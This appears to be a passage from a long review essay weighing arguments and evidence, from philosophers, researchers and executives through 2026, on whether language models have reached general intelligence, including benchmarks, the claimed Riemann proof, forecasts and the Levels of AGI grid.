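Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The "AI-complete" problem Bostrom described was understanding language as well as a human adult does. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI much earlier, to when machines "started to have language", and he counts the first large language models as general although they were barely articulate. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class of problems if a full solution to it would also give solutions to all the others, but a partial solution may give none. Completeness therefore doesn't show that the early models were general, and he has to rely on the evidence that they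 could do new tasks.

Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that a language model has no clean division between its linguistic and reasoning abilities, and that it can call on other software where it is weak. He's right that facts about human brains don't settle how a neural network works. But because the two differ, people should also be careful about inferring a model's other abilities from its fluency. A person who talks well about cooking can usually make dinner, but a model's abilities may not go together in the same way. The chess forecasters went wrong by assuming that a machine's abilities would.

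### Breadth with enough depth

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues 2026), published in *Nature* in February, goes further and argues that current language models have enough depth, as well as breadth, to be generally intelligent in the sense that individual people are. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science.

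Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which they spell out as breadth with sufficient depth. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists the domains as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and explains depth as strong performance in them, not just superficial engagement. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think it is enough to work with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

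Next they remove requirements they think don't belong. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect or master every field, because no person does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people. Chen complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and he has a point. A critic who wants one machine to match both the best mathematician and the best novelist is asking for something no human has ever done.

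Comparing models with a single person may make them look more impressive than they are. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, noted that models have memory, data and energy that no human has. The commenter likened praising their performance to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that "we achieved flight". That objection matters only if the definition of general intelligence takes these resources into account, and the one used to argue that today's models are general does not.

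A bigger difficulty is that people's gaps, unlike models', are mostly in things they could learn but haven't. Someone who can't keep accounts has usually never tried to learn, and most adults could pick up a new card game or filing system in an afternoon. A list of what a person can do today therefore understates that person's breadth. It is reasonable to discount a model's gaps when a short explanation would close them, but much less clear that this is reasonable when they remain however often someone explains the task.

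In the third step, Chen and colleagues say that understanding should be inferred in machines the same way it is in people. People infer that others understand from their conversation, behaviour and success at solving problems, without looking inside their heads, because understanding is the best explanation of what they observe. Chen and colleagues add that no single test is decisive, but that evidence accumulates.

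They sort that evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it takes | Their verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people manage it |

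For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The result is impressive but weak evidence of general ability, because listeners assume that a fluent answer comes from an intelligent speaker, so a test of conversation partly measures listeners' assumptions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already described this as a "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the film character whom people take seriously solely because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

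The second tier is much stronger, but olympiad problems resemble chess in having fixed rules and answers that examiners can check. The last item, competent creative and practical reasoning, would best separate a general system from a collection of narrow talents, though no comparable competition tests for it.

### What behaviour can prove

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus disputed the conclusion in a published response. Several philosophers instead criticized the reasoning, and Tim Maudlin challenged its first step. In the Daily Nous discussion, he argued that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation by storing a suitable reply to every possible exchange. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

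Nobody could build the table either. With only 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible messages of a thousand characters, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks it doesn't matter, because his point is about the concept of intelligence. He argues that if an unintelligent system could behave perfectly, intelligence must be something more than behaviour.

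This objection seems right against a definition of intelligence in the everyday sense, but it has no force against Bostrom's performance test, which the lookup table would pass. It also weakens the inference from behaviour to intelligence less than Maudlin suggests. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers has no room for 10¹⁴³¹ stored replies, so when it answers new questions well, it must be working out most of the answers. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes the disputed point that the models are unintelligent.

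Maudlin's other argument is better. He says that the origin of a behaviour is evidence about what produced it. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. Chen and colleagues call it biased to demand more of machines than of people, but Maudlin thinks that doing so uses all the available information.

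Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that when a person passes a good law exam, we assume they have a range of related abilities, but that developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the test.

Passing an exam can be weaker evidence of broad competence in a language model than in a person. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people with broad legal competence pass an exam, and 5% of people without it do. Someone who began at even odds should be 95% confident that a person who passes is competent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. Now suppose a model trained on past papers would also have a 95% chance of passing if it had that competence, but a 60% chance if it didn't. Starting from even odds again, a pass justifies only about 61% confidence that the model is competent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

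Weak evidence can add up. Each pass of that kind multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. If some broad competence would help with ten different tests, passing all ten multiplies the odds that a model has it by about 99. That calculation assumes the tests are independent, meaning that a model without the competence would have to get through each one separately. If the developer prepared the model for all ten in the same way, ten passes might be worth little more than one. So Maudlin is right to discount the evidence, but Chen and colleagues are right that breadth can make up for the discount. How much it makes up depends on how different the tests are from each other and from the training material, which researchers can investigate.

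No number of tests would satisfy Maudlin, though. Another commenter asked whether he would ever count a system as intelligent on performance alone, if it worked very differently from a person. "No, of course not," he replied. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call such an objection prescriptive, because it requires a machine to work in a certain way whatever it can do. An empirical objection predicts that a machine of a certain kind will fail at something, so a success can refute it. They reject prescriptive objections and say that if a test isn't sufficient, someone should amend it. That is fair, but it also lets critics change the tests, which enthusiasts complain about when they talk of the AI effect.

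### How well the replies work

Chen and colleagues also answer a series of standard objections in a few sentences each, and some answers are much stronger than others.

Language models have solved truly new problems, such as those set each year for olympiads. They should fail at this if the "stochastic parrot" objection is right that they merely recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. In February 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports said that models could only interpolate between things they had seen, and that there was no evidence they could produce original proofs. By September, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra had helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

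Another commenter in that thread doubted that the contrast between interpolation and extrapolation means much for such systems. If the training examples have one variable that runs from 0 to 10, then 5 is interpolation and 15 is extrapolation. But if each example has 5,000 independent features, and each feature of a new example has a 99.9% chance of falling within the range already seen, the chance that all of them do is only about 0.7% (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). By that measure, almost every new case is extrapolation. A critic can still say that the model doesn't really understand the proof it has found, but that is no longer a reason to expect the model to fail.

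The reply about autonomy is also fairly good. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, writing on Daily Nous, thought this reply much too hasty, since general intelligence might well require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued more fully that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so whoever chooses it is supplying the general intelligence.

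That complaint is reasonable for an oracle, but it applies less to an agent, which chooses its own intermediate steps once someone has given it a main goal. Most employees work this way too, and a bookkeeper doesn't lack general intelligence just because the firm decided that it wanted accounts.

Chen and colleagues answer the charge that language models have no inner model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with a famous argument by the philosopher John Searle, which they don't address. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook well enough to write sensible answers in the language without understanding them. Anyone persuaded by Searle will think that correct predictions are not enough. The definition Chen and colleagues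 use is still useful for judging performance, because critics can look for questions about changed circumstances that a model gets wrong.

Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, suggested a different limit. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or policy reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. Language models learn from the opinions, so they have no access to those reasons, and law professors have found that the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. One commenter answered that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The comparison also does little to weaken Chen and colleagues' case, because law students have general intelligence.

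Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently make things up, by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. This shows that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence, but a better version of the objection is about the kind of error. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi observed that models make mistakes completely unlike human ones. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge runs out, and guessed that the professor's errors would tend to fall there, whereas a model's are "completely unpredictable". That is a strong claim to make without data, but it would be easy to test by asking professors and models to mark their doubtful answers, then counting the mistakes among the marked and unmarked ones. Employers would care about the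 result, since an assistant who can tell when to check an answer is much more useful.

They argue that demanding a body reflects anthropocentric bias. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, they say, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that they had themselves defined general intelligence by what humans can do. Some of the cognitive tasks humans do involve moving about and handling things. The radio alien might be very intelligent and still not meet that definition.

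Story is right that the standard shifts. Chen and colleagues can measure machines against people or treat human abilities as a parochial standard, but not both. They could repair the argument by leaving physical skills off the list from the start. The conclusion would then cover only cognitive work that needs no body, which is narrower than "human-level intelligence" suggests. Conner also thought Hawking was a poor example, because Hawking had a body. As Conner understands it, the more serious argument for embodiment is that general intelligence has to respond to feedback from its surroundings.

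*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the same article, criticizes another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use interchangeably with superintelligence. A reader who accepts that today's models have general intelligence could therefore come away believing that they are superintelligent.

Chen and colleagues are least convincing when they answer the objection that language models need vast amounts of data, while children pick up concepts from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess because a finished player's strength doesn't depend on the length of the training, but learning is itself one of the things a general intelligence is supposed to be able to do. Bostrom includes it with reasoning and planning in his description of human-level machines. If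 a firm invents a procedure and has only a dozen worked examples of it, only a quick learner can take over the job, however much a slower one has already mastered.

Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better after reading far less. That standard exceeds human ability, so a system can match people without meeting it. Chen and colleagues would do better to answer with in-context learning, since a model that learns a firm's procedure from a dozen examples in its prompt has done what the firm needed. Experiments are needed to test how reliably models can do this and whether they keep what they learn.

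### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived. One was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing for the launch, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried reported. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as leaving readers to decide for themselves and adding, "I think we're there." OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

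Brockman did not define AGI at the briefing or name a test that Astra had passed. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) reprinted these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the statement as a historical claim that people may look back on Astra as the start of a period. That claim could turn out to be true even if Astra itself fell short of human level, much as the first smartphone began an era without most of the features of later ones.

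Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. In the post, quoted in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), he said that about 100,000 Nvidia processors were used to train Astra and promised 400,000 more, but he gave no definition of AGI or test for it either. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes his commercial interest and points out that he had made the same announcement in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he had told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, though an AI that is general only for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from a narrow one.

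The demonstrations at the launch are better evidence than either man's opinion. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court, and said Astra could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. One system that does all of this has the breadth Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind, and more depth than anything available when they wrote. But OpenAI chose the demonstrations, and Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such work in the real world without critical errors.

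Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has tried Astra and is not persuaded. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do, and faster, would pass any test that compares it with one person. But it is unclear whether Astra can do everything he does or only the tasks he gave it.

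## The case that they are not yet general

People who deny that general AI has arrived often claim both that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to be generally intelligent, however well it performs, and that today's systems, though broad, still can't do certain things that people can. A new result can show that a model has gained a missing ability, but someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of thing can accept the result without changing their mind.

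### Whether a language model is the wrong kind of thing

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their February 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that matching human outputs is different from coping with novelty. A model trained on a benchmark, or on very similar questions, may do much worse on problems that differ only slightly. One study they cite found medical models that still gave correct answers when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed a little.

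They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. In 1964 two psychologists, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, reported training pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody would infer that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

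Both examples are good, but they support only the narrower conclusion that a difference in process is a reason to look for failures, which critics still have to find. The pigeons seem unintelligent because everyone knows how little else a pigeon can do. In the news experiment, the models also behaved differently from people, since they were confident where people hedged. If the models had hedged in the same places, their different criteria would be a much weaker reason to doubt their ratings.

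Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence and that others later weakened the definition, partly by measuring it in economic terms. But in 1997 Mark Gubrud had already tied the term to replacing people at work.

In *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence objects to a different step in Chen and colleagues' argument, the comparison of people and language models as two black boxes known only by their outputs. He calls this symmetry fictitious. He argues that intelligence is the only available explanation of what people do, because nobody fully understands how human minds work. Engineers do know the principle behind a language model, statistical training to predict text, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without assuming that it understands anything. In his view, establishing AGI would require finding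 behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. People might eventually fail it too, if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces speech, but nobody would then conclude that speakers had never understood what they were saying. Vannacci also confuses how a system arose with what it can do. Natural selection explains where crows' brains came from, but a crow may still have worked out how to open a box.

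### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in January that language models succeed "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He argued that they will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, an internal way of predicting what will happen next and what an action would cause. Without one, he said, a system cannot plan. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models from video.

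He supports this with some arithmetic, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported in Chinese in November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about three bytes each, which comes to 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

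So a small child has taken in about as much raw data through sight alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. But raw data is a poor measure of what anyone can learn, since what a child sees usually barely changes from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes of visual data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun's conclusion is also about training on text alone, whereas leading models also learn from images and from trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

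LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since offered experimental evidence in a study released on 29 October, which Cadot (2026) describes in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. They claim that a small model trained on suitable data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If so, there is a much more efficient way to build a world model, but that wouldn't show that language models can't develop one less efficiently.

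In January LeCun said he could not imagine building agents that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in July that agents built on language models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. He added in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he had seen no progress on world models in the meantime. Either language models can predict consequences well enough to plan such work, or the work needs less foresight than LeCun supposed.

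LeCun reasonably answers that software is unusually predictable. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that language models excel at programming and mathematics but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His argument is now about a missing ability, and a robot controlled by a language model could refute it by doing the chores in an unfamiliar house without special training. Nobody had built such a robot when he spoke.

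### What the Riemann proof changes

Mathematics is a hard test for the view that language models only approximate intelligence. In February, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed early AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said the proofs mainly reflected fast search and recombination of existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

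On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a well-known problem that dates from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to *n* is within roughly √*n* of what it would be if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. For *n* = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, while √*n* is 1,000.

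The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, have verified it. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that people had for decades singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a problem whose solution by AI would be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it hard to argue that AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it.

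In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and he thinks a generally intelligent system would not have needed that guidance. The work also relied on Lean and its library mathlib, whose two million lines took many contributors years to write. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

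Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is partly right. He identifies a plausible shortcut, since a system with a reliable checker can make an enormous number of attempts, so success in mathematics may not carry over to negotiating a contract. But Deep Blue could only output chess moves, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing, programming and office work. To show that the proof is a narrow achievement, Marcus would need to show that the system behind it does badly elsewhere.

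In October, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed the system's design, its training or how often it failed. He thought the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean with no generality. This is a much better position than ruling out language models in principle, because OpenAI could settle a good part of the question by publishing the details.

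De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. That may describe well what mathematicians want. Aaronson also expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The objection doesn't show that the machine failed to solve the problem, but it does point to another ability, since good mathematicians can explain what they have found. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of one forecaster's predictions, notes that several people doubted AI agents could explain their own results well enough to write the paper.

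### Todd's answer, definition by definition

Todd asks whether the systems available when he wrote, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, met four prominent definitions of AGI. He doesn't object to how language models work.

| Source of the definition | What it requires | Todd's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023 | Matching the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | No. The systems are "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent" AGI |
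| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Human level on ten cognitive abilities, scored as 100% | No. GPT-5 scored 57%, and he doubts GPT-5.4 would reach 100% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Being at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | No. Almost everyone is still better at some of them |
| OpenAI | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Clearly not |

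Todd's conclusion that AI systems do not meet OpenAI's definition depends on a strict reading of it. He takes it to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for "almost any job", but OpenAI's wording is "most economically valuable work". A system that did 60% of that work better than people would fit OpenAI's wording but not Todd's reading. He was probably still right about the systems of the time, because they were not autonomous enough to meet the definition.

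Hinton's definition covers nearly everything, so a system with a few large gaps does not meet it. Todd named several things that almost anyone did better than the models, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, learning from long experience, and judging how confident to be. He also thought the models were weaker than experts at original research and at leading a company.

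That list needs regular updating. Todd (2026) admitted in October, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that he and most other forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months. AI has clearly become better at navigating websites, for instance. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) lists a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That score doesn't show that Astra could pilot a drone, another of Todd's examples.

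### Learning quickly and remembering

Todd also wrote that the best models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, a game that takes many hours of exploring and planning. Models closed that gap within months. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's later model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need, according to Planned Obsolescence.

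This is only modest evidence of quick learning, because people have written a great deal about Pokémon and the models were trained on much of it. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it is newer. Agents with software designed for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. That is far below a top player with 50 hours' practice, though it doesn't show how the agents compare with an ordinary beginner. Astra did well, however, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. To close the gap, a model would have to learn newly released games about as quickly as people do, without help designed for each one.

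Joscha Bach complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less in training. LeCun puts the training text at 20 trillion tokens. If each token is counted as a word, someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 400,000 years to finish it. A model that reached the same ability after reading only what an educated adult has read would answer Bach's complaint. The achievements of 2026 do little to answer it, because they came from models trained on far more. The need for so much data matters most in areas where data is scarce, such as rare diseases or a firm's private procedures.

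Continual learning is a separate problem. An employee who makes a mistake in March can remember it in September, whereas Todd put the limit on models' learning from experience at about a week. Notes help, but an agent has to write down the right lesson and find it later. An employer could test this by keeping an agent in the same job for six months, without retraining it, and comparing its error rate with a fresh copy's. If the experienced agent made far fewer mistakes, as an experienced employee usually would, the gap would be mostly closed. In July Wiblin had seen no progress on continual learning, although agents had become much more useful without it.

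### Finishing long work

Agents improved mainly because they made fewer mistakes at each step. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make an unreliable agent dependable enough for everyday use.

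METR, which tests AI systems, measures this progress by the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks that a model completes at least half the time. Wiblin reports that this length had been doubling about every four months and that by July the best models had reached the limit of METR's tests. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds half the time on a set of tasks always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate only to about 67%.

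These tasks also have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. The human times come from people new to the code, and an experienced employee might finish some tasks in as little as a tenth of the time. So this gap has narrowed a great deal for software, but much less for work that depends on other people.

Planning an event is a good test of that kind of work, because guests change their minds and suppliers don't reply. In August, Planned Obsolescence judged it unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and considered a wedding for 100 still far beyond agents' abilities. An agent that organised ordinary weddings from start to finish, at a success rate couples would accept from a human planner, would close most of this gap.

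Better estimates of their own uncertainty would also help agents, which could then check with the user instead of booking the wrong venue. Researchers could test this by having a model attach a probability to each answer, then checking that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct, including on unfamiliar subjects. The news-source experiment dates from 2025, so someone should repeat it with current models before citing it against them.

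### Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts

In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to Kahn, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He expected AGI in five to ten years, perhaps after one or two more breakthroughs.

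Later in 2026 Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI to two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That moved the expected date from 2031 at the soonest to 2028 or 2029. He did not lower his standard for AGI, which was still the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Hassabis considers it much harder to come up with an important conjecture than to prove one. Alpöge and Claude proved a conjecture that came from Bernhard Riemann, so their success doesn't show that AI can do the harder task. Ben Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is similar but vaguer. He would need to specify what Astra could produce that would change his mind.

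Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence of originality, because the model could not have read the answer. Failure would be harder to interpret, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed either, and the model might fail because far less text existed then to train it on.

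Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human ability, including exceptional achievements. Digg reported in November 2026, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Because his forecast is for a lower standard, it is compatible with Hassabis's later date. Neither man thinks his own standard has been met yet.

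### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds Brundage needs a better than about 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average (20,000 / 22,000). Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

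The rules allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task, but not ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide. The evidence in December 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Task | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible, but needs a trial on a film the model has not read about |
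| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | Plausible, with the same condition |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Open, because the prose must be good as well as accurate |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close, given ARC-AGI-3, though *Slay the Spire 2* suggests limits |
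| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open. Software can check that a case exists, but judges must assess the argument |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents build whole applications, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are demanding |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
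| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable. The Riemann proof is important enough, but Alpöge guided it |
| Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check | Probably met in ability, but needs the agreed trial |

Progress has been clearest on the last task. Besides the Riemann proof, AGI Society reports that Astra formalised a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after a stronger internal OpenAI model had found it. To pass the agreed trial, a system must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only about a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰).

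Writing books and screenplays looks furthest from AI's reach, and Planned Obsolescence still described agents' writing as poor in August. Brundage can win without those two tasks, but only if AI succeeds at everything else on the list, including a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little or no human help. Marcus could therefore win even if AI matched most adults at every task, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

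## The case against a single scale

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived usually assume the same scale, from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and differ on how far along it today's systems are. Some researchers think using a single scale is a mistake, because a system's position on it can't show whether the system falls short of AGI in breadth, as a chess engine does, or in depth, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

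### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a Google DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, proposed measuring breadth and depth separately. Its grid has rows for levels of performance and two columns for breadth. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

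| Level | Standard | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
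| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) first called Level 4 "Virtuoso". They renamed it in a revised text, titled *Position*, but kept the placements the same.

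"Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A surgical system would likewise be compared with surgeons, as Todd recommends. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some of them. By this rule, the language models of September 2023 were Emerging AGI, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

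Later papers sometimes misreport the grid. Its five levels measure performance, and generality has only two values, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the levels as degrees of generality. Another summary lists "ChatGPT4.5" among the examples, although no such model existed in 2023.

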